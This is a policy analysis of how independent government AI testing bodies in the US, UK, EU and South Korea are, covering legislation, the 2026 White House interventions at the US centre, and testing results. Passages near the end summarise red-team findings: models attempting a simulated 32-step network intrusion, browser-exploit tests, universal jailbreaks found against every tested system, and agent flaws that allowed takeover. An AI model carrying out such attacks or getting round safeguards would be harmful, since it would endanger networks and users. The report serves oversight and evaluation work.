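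Publication rates were fairly strongly correlated with civil liberties, but the institutions' independence seemed to have only a limited effect. This favours the constituency explanation, since it suggests that getting reports published depends more on an open society than on an auditor's formal position. But governments that respect civil liberties may simply be more tolerant of embarrassing audits.

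A perfect publication record would not show whether an institution had softened its findings. Pressure can also begin after a report comes out. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, published a report finding that the market might not supply enough electricity. Ministers and officials then complained that Ofgem had strayed into policy.

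## What the law gives AI testing bodies

Most of the regulators and auditors in the OECD's and IDI's surveys have a statute that sets out their duties. The US testing centre and the UK's AISI have no such statute. The European Union's AI Office and South Korea's AI Safety Institute appear in legislation, but that legislation does not make either body independent of the officials above it.

### Who controls the four bodies

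The US Commerce Department set up its AI testing centre in 2023, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Commerce Secretary or the White House can replace its head at any time and for any reason. In April 2026, the White House removed a newly chosen leader after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

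Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The centre has no duty to publish its results and no power to make developers hand over a model. Developers give it pre-release access under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which makes the tests more thorough. A company that disliked the results could stop supplying these versions.

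The Commerce Department itself has much more power over developers. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month President Trump also signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". This review is voluntary too, and under the order the Treasury and two security agencies, not the centre, must develop the tests.

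AISI's legal position is much the same. It is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament created it, so ministers could close it without Parliament's approval. The department appoints AISI's head and sets its budget out of the money Parliament approves. AISI does not have to publish its findings and cannot compel developers to hand over anything.

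AISI is much better funded than the US centre, though. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the US centre's, and AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. Transformer's ratio is lower because it counts a government loan that raises the US figure from about $10 million to about $15 million this year. Both ratios put AISI's funding at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

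A European Commission decision of January 2024 created the EU AI Office within the Commission's digital policy department. Its head is a Commission official, whom EU staff rules make hard to dismiss but easy to move to another job. The office's money and posts come out of the Commission's budget. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks, but it has no general duty to publish its evaluations of them.

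South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it. The Act gives the institute research and testing duties, while the ministry holds the powers over companies. Developers of the largest models must assess their risks and send the results to the minister, who can demand documents and order inspections if a breach seems likely. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

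### Independence from government and power over developers

The table sorts these rules under the five headings of Gilardi's index of formal independence. It is an illustration rather than a formal scoring, because Gilardi designed the index for regulators and three of these bodies do not regulate.

| Heading | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term | Department appoints; no statutory term | Commission appoints and can reassign | Works within ETRI; no statutory term |
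| Board | None | None | None, but outside experts advise | None |
| Government and parliament | Commerce Department and White House can direct it | Answers to ministers | Commission takes its formal decisions | Science ministry oversees it |
| Finances and organisation | Congress votes the money; Commerce controls staffing | Department controls both | Commission controls both | Mainly state funding through ETRI |
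| Regulatory powers | None | None | Extensive, in the Commission's name | None; the ministry has them |

Only the last row clearly separates the AI Office from the others. Suppose a researcher gave it full marks for powers and, for simplicity, nothing under the other four headings. Its total would be 0.20, compared with 0 for a body with nothing under any heading. The whole difference would come from the office's power over developers, which doesn't affect how easily the Commission can interfere with its work. Hanretty and Koop criticise such indices for counting power as independence in this way. Gilardi's convention would avoid the problem here, because he scored cases where a ministry regulated directly as 0, and the AI Office is in effect part of a ministry.

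Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

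A developer can release a model in Europe without the AI Office's approval, but the office can act afterwards.

The office uses these powers under commissioners who have other goals. The commissioner in charge of it must also promote Europe's technology industry, and the Commission could have reason to delay a fine on a US company during trade talks with the United States. EU law limits this risk in two ways. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, though this protects the office better from those governments than from its own superiors. The AI Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts who can formally warn the office about a dangerous model. The Commission does not have to act on a warning, but ignoring one would be harder to justify.

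The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge them. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that large penalties take years. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later.

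In the American, European and Korean arrangements, the organisation above the testers holds the legal power over developers. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw must persuade a superior to act, and that superior also controls the evaluator's job and budget.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress has considered five main proposals to change the US position. One would establish the existing centre in law for five years, and the other four would give the Commerce Department new regulatory duties.

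| Proposal | Position in government | Access to models | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Centre stays in NIST, with a legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Passed by a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Centre moves out of NIST but stays in Commerce | Licensed private auditors get full access | Draft, later split into separate bills |
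| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce office | Licensed private auditors assess developers | Introduced in July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Private verification, then government approval before release | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | Government evaluators work inside companies | Discussion draft |

The House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish until the law expired after five years. But the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) adds almost nothing to the centre's independence. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, through an under secretary, and the text sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. The director "may" publish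 evaluations, subject to NIST's internal review. The two most serious intrusions that Transformer reports from 2026, the removal of the new leader and a halt to publication, would therefore still be possible.

The bill addresses companies' fears more carefully. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no US federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the related activity. These protections should make companies more willing to share a model. The consent rule could also give them a partial veto over reports, since an account of how an unreleased model failed a test would probably contain something the developer had supplied. The bill also exempts such information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can sue for government documents, so journalists and researchers would lose one of the few legal tools they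 could use on the centre's behalf.

The committee mainly debated funding. H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 specialists at salaries as high as the Vice President's.

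The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published as a draft in June, included the $100 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and open their records and systems to it. They would also have to publish their risk assessment results before releasing a new model. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The centre would license the auditors but would gain no right to inspect the models itself, and Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

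The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft in that form but argued that a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The draft's rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new Under Secretary for AI Security would take on most other duties: writing the rules, licensing auditors and receiving incident reports.

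*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July text, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the powerful post of Under Secretary. The text provided no money or special hiring powers and did not mention the existing centre. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. This matters for independence because senators can block a dismissed official's successor only if the post needs their consent.

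A power to test models is also of little use without enough staff to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any. If the centre missed its deadline, developers could go ahead. A government could therefore weaken the requirement by keeping the centre's budget small, without repealing the requirement or dismissing anyone.

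By December the proposals were stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

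The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would have government staff test models, both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. Testers would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill. The centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The bill would include civil penalties and mandatory incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Evaluators who work every day beside the people they check may also come to share their outlook, which is a well-known way that regulators are captured.

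None of the five has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the bills from the June draft had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when any bills it has not passed will lapse.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities may not be enough to enact a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump favours "self-policing" and has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. If he vetoed a bill and everyone voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him,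 which would leave the Democrats up to 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

### What the Slaughter ruling leaves available

None of these proposals seems designed to give an AI regulator the protection from removal that Federal Trade Commission members used to have. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not grant it anyway, because the ruling left room for such protection mainly in bodies that exercise no executive power. The United States has no AI regulator whose status a court could have tested, so the table below is inferred from the ruling and older cases.

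| Type of AI body | Could its head have for-cause protection? |
|---|---|
| Writes binding rules, licenses auditors or blocks models | Probably not |
| Tests models and advises the executive, as under H.R. 9363 | Uncertain |
| Tests models and reports to Congress, as part of the legislative branch | Probably, if it has no power to enforce anything |

The regulators in the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills belong in the first row because they would make rules with the force of law, which is one of the powers that the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection for having.

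It is harder to tell whether the ruling covers the director under H.R. 9363. The director would sign agreements for the government, run its testing programme and advise the National Security Council. A court could easily regard that as carrying out the law for the president, even though the bill denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Congress would be taking a risk if it added for-cause protection to the bill and left the centre inside the Commerce Department.

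A testing body within Congress would have a stronger legal basis. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that officials appointed by Congress may investigate and gather information, but not enforce the law. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), already works this way, and its head serves a 15-year term.

Such a body would not have to rely entirely on developers' consent, because Congress can subpoena information it needs to legislate, and GAO can already seek some private records through the courts. It is much less clear whether a subpoena could make a company hand over a working model and not just documents about it. The body could not order a company to fix the problems it found. Congress would have to choose between a tester that is hard to intimidate and one that can stop a release, or create both and have the first report on models that the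 second regulates.

The July FRONTIER Act contained a small step in this direction. GAO would have to report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent of the companies they audited, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary on the Act.

Congress can also protect an AI testing body without limiting the president's power to dismiss its officials. It could require the body to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, or to send its full findings to a congressional committee on the same day as to ministers. It could also require the Senate to confirm the body's head. The ruling on the president's dismissal power does not obviously threaten any of these measures.

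A duty to publish within 60 days, for example, would resemble legal limits on central bank lending in that outsiders could easily spot a breach. A president could still dismiss a director for obeying the rule, but a missing report would be obvious, and the successor would face the same duty. The rule would need an exception for dangerous details, and a government could abuse it. Requiring the body to publish at least the model's name, the test date and the broad result would make abuse easier to detect.

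These constraints apply in the US but not in the UK. Parliament could pass a single act that establishes AISI in statute, protects its head from dismissal and gives it powers over developers, but it has so far chosen not to.

### Where to put an AI testing body

Some arguments for keeping an AI testing body close to ministers are practical. A government may have only days to respond when a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. Disclosing the tests can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon is partly a set of instructions. The US centre's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government take part.

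However, neither speed nor secrecy requires political control. GAO employs staff with security clearances and issues classified reports, although it belongs to Congress. An independent body could also send urgent findings to ministers within hours. The law would only have to require the body to share its findings, without letting ministers change them.

A better argument for closer ties to government is that an independent tester can't make anyone safer if nobody reads its reports. The US centre tested Anthropic's models shortly before the government forced the company to withdraw them, but Transformer found that its work seemed to have little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. In October 2026 a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the centre's leaders closer to the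 president's staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of closer ties also told AP that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money.

The main argument for separation is that the same officials could otherwise soften the findings. AP reports that critics of the White House arrangement fear it might alter or mute results to please the technology industry. Even without bribes or threats, a government that has promised to lead the world in AI has a reason to dislike evidence that its companies' products are dangerous.

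The Commerce Department has a particular conflict of interest because its mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets. Any of these moves would put a different cabinet member in charge, which might reduce the conflict but would not make the centre more independent of the president.

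Separation from the government also would not free an AI testing body from industry. Before the White House had settled its plans, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review by intelligence officials, under rules that industry executives had helped to design, would be independent of neither government nor industry. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A testing body must hire from the companies it examines and may lose its staff to them later. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to join the centre for "tours of duty". That may be the only realistic way to recruit them, but someone who expects to return to a developer in two years has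 reason not to offend it.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also considered a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by US brokerage firms and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could afford good salaries without relying on Congress for money, but it would depend on the few companies that build the most advanced models, and losing one could greatly reduce its budget. Thousands of brokerage firms share the cost of the financial authority, so no single firm has that much leverage.

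AISI shows that a body inside a ministry can be influential without a statute. Transformer found that it has more influence across government than the US centre, works closely with the national cybersecurity agency, and has a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister on AI. The two bodies have almost identical legal positions, so the law cannot explain the difference. AISI has much more money and many more staff than the US centre, and British ministers have wanted its advice. A future government that did not want that advice could remove AISI's money, staff and influence without changing the law.

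## The record of the US AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US testing centre has had three names since 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors, had to stop publishing model assessments for a time and came under closer White House supervision. No statute protects the centre, so the administration could do all this without changing a law. Members of Congress, journalists and at least one developer objected, so the centre is a useful test of what outside support can achieve without legal protection.

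### Three names and a flat budget

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, it would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That year the institute and its British counterpart also tested models together before release, and NIST published the results.

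President Trump repealed Biden's order, but the institute continued to operate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its main role seemed largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

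One of the centre's duties fits poorly with impartial testing. Since at least 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that defends US companies abroad has some reason not to publish results that would embarrass them.

FedScoop reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The first of those budgets was passed under Biden, so the low funding did not begin as a punishment by the Trump administration.

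### April and May 2026: a director and a web page disappear

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he lost the post after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official said only that the department had decided to choose someone else. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

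The dispute with Anthropic is a more likely reason for Burns's removal than concern about a conflict of interest. The administration could reasonably have had that concern, because Burns would have overseen tests of his former employers' models. But past work for a developer did not rule out a senior job at the centre. Transformer notes that the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment work at OpenAI, and he was still in his post in July.

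His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

In May, details of the centre's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the department's website without explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI testing. The story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, does not suggest that the agreements ended.

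### June and July 2026: the publication halt

Trump signed that order in June. About a week later, according to unnamed sources in the same story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and described a joint effort across government, but did not deny the halt.

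Security may have been one motive, since new models had become capable of cyberattacks, and rivalry between agencies may have been another. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

Several pieces of the centre's work came out after June, so the halt was narrower than some later coverage implied. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

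| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK's AISI | A Chinese model |
| October | DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre | Chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | How much a model adds to what people could do without it |

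The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), appeared only about six weeks after the reported halt. The last, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February.

The last assessments devoted to a single American model on NIST's list of the centre's work seem to date from 2024. None has appeared since June, but this gap began long before the halt. In 2025 and early 2026, the centre's evaluations of named models covered Chinese systems such as Kimi K2 Thinking (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).

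The centre's assessments of Chinese models stopped covering whether the models repeated Communist Party talking points. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cites a press report that the centre no longer published this information. Evidence of Chinese propaganda is unlikely to have embarrassed the administration, so a wish to protect American companies cannot explain everything the centre left out.

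Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. The department confirmed his departure and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the centre (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). In the letter, Khanna cites reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but elsewhere writes that Fall resigned. The evidence of White House involvement is much stronger for Burns.

### Who decided on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

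The government made its most drastic decisions about AI models during the same weeks. In June it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anthropic then withdrew the models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the government's action to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

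The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, formally issued the restriction, but the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on it. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model and later held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. The people who fought over the decision included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked at the centre. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

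The centre also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI at first limited the model's release at the government's request. Lawfare describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

A testing body can be useful without making the final decision. A laboratory that finds bacteria in food, for example, does not usually order the recall. The centre's small part in these decisions would be a failure only if officials disregarded its test results. Outsiders cannot check whether they did because the government has not published the results, which might have supported the restriction, its removal, both or neither. Transformer's account is also the main public source on the centre's role, and much of its material on the struggle over the decision comes from other outlets' reporting.

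### Closer White House supervision

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to CNA, a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his post. If the official was right, the department chose to share control of the centre months before October, and before the publication halt.

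Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An informal arrangement can change without outsiders noticing. Later that month Cairncross left his post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting national cyber director while the Senate considered a permanent successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton already led the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. No public document shows whether the centre's staff now answer to him.

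The table separates the public facts from the claims that rest on unnamed sources.

| Event | Public facts | Claims from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | Fall became director in his place | The White House forced Burns out because of Anthropic |
| Missing agreement details, May | They disappeared from the department's website | The White House ordered this |
| Publication halt, June | Assessments of Chinese models appeared again in July | Cairncross and others ordered the halt |
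| Fall's resignation, July | The department confirmed it and named Raman acting head | None that would show he was forced out |
| White House supervision, October and November | The administration has published no order | Staff report to White House officials |

The claims about who gave the orders come from several news organisations with different sources, and they are consistent. Still, the public record would look much the same if the department had made some of these decisions itself. When a president dismisses a member of the Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, the member has a letter to take to court.

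### Could White House access help the centre?

Some people argue that staff who work closely with the president's advisers will have more influence, and perhaps more money. The events of June support the claim about influence, because the centre had technical knowledge of Anthropic's models but the people making the decision were mostly in the White House.

Kratsios is also a plausible ally. He told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Transformer reported the same month that the centre was expected to have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for AI models.

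The results so far are less encouraging. If Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre since April, the centre already had two powerful backers when others decided what to do about Anthropic's models. Cairncross was also reportedly among those who ordered the publication halt. The centre's annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

More access could still help, especially if senior testers attend the meetings where officials make decisions. But the testers would then depend even more on those officials' goodwill, since an adviser who often brings unwelcome results can lose access without being fired.

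### What Congress, OpenAI and the public achieved

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the loss of both directors, the removal of the agreement details and the block on publication, and to reply by 1 September. No answer seems to have become public. As a member of the minority party, Khanna could not force Lutnick to reply. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and could then use a subpoena to ask the same questions.

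Members of both parties have supported the bill to establish the centre in law, but Congress has not passed it.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, defended it before Khanna did. In June the company called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. It had practical reasons to do so, because the centre knew the leading developers and could run sophisticated tests, whereas security officials might find a model risky and delay its release.

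This support is an awkward form of protection, because a company that provides both political support and pre-release access could withdraw both after a damaging report. The support does not prove that OpenAI had captured the centre, since a careful developer can also benefit from competent testing.

The public is worried about AI but has paid little attention to the centre. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. Voters who hold this view may not know that a government testing body exists, let alone that it had to stop publishing. The centre has had no public support comparable to the crowd that protected the headquarters of Indonesia's anti-corruption commission in 2012.

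None of these groups got the centre a permanent director or a larger appropriation. Raman was still doing the director's job alongside his own in November.

Publication partly resumed, but it is doubtful that outside pressure was responsible. The July assessments came out before Khanna's letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them. Press coverage and OpenAI's appeal came earlier, in June, and may have helped. But the halt was supposed to last only while officials carried out the executive order, so they might have lifted it anyway.

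The centre therefore fits the idea that law and outside support work best together. Its supporters could object to what happened, but there was no fixed term, notice requirement or duty to publish that they could cite. Without such a rule, it was hard even to show that the administration had done anything improper.

### How independent is the centre?

The centre has little practical independence from politicians. They reportedly removed a director because of his former employer, decided when the centre could publish and changed whom its staff reported to. A measure of vulnerability like Hanretty and Koop's would count neither of the 2026 departures, because both came more than a year after the change of government.

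There is no public evidence that officials changed a test result. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as before. Officials in Washington would have struggled to alter the Kimi K3 findings secretly, because British testers had worked on them too.

Staff have become more exposed to that kind of pressure. In August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference, including commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The policy applies to the department and its agencies. The letter is mainly about economic and population statistics, so it is evidence that a safeguard has weakened, but not that anyone has interfered with AI testing.

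### How effective is it?

The centre has published useful and specific findings. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

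| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | Not given in the summary | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be a harder target. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary users would not get the same results from those models.

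The assessment came out four days before Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, planned to let anyone download the model. This gave companies some warning that a freely available model could attack weakly defended networks. The centre could not make Moonshot improve the model's safeguards, which users can get around anyway if they run the model themselves.

Scale AI tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered a question even after identifying a possible dangerous use. Scale AI published the test and the results, though the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

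American developers have acted on at least some of the centre's findings. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

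Fewer such results are visible in 2026. Transformer compared the safety documents published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. The measure is imperfect because developers choose what to include and the centre may report some flaws privately. But AISI was testing models from the same companies, with more than three times as many staff.

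## The record of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has no more legal protection than the US centre, yet in 2026 it published unflattering findings about American models, and the prime minister acted on its warnings. In September it lost access to some new models, apparently at the White House's request. It regained access a few weeks later without any change in the law.

### Money, pay and a move to the prime minister's office

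AISI's budget is about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but did not say over what period. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

AISI can also pay technical experts twice the usual civil service salary. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that the government counts these salaries as investment in research and has simplified AISI's hiring approvals. These freedoms are administrative exceptions, which ministers could end.

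Ministers also decide which department AISI belongs to. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office. It now comes under the same office as a new AI Taskforce, led by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* states that the taskforce's remit is to improve public services and increase growth. The move therefore brings AISI closer to the prime minister, but also to officials whose success depends on people using the products AISI tests.

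### How AISI obtains models

Before an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British government access to their models before release. Six months later, *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI their latest models. It added that access usually meant sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. Testers could not examine the training data.

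AISI's access to models then improved without a new law. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate with AISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may learn things from AISI that no private tester could tell it.

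### What AISI has found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiled two years of test results in December 2025. The institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

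AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how quickly the institute can influence ministers. It published its results within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, which was the first to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later, the minister Liz Kendall sent an open letter to business leaders. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that she cited AISI's judgement that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before.

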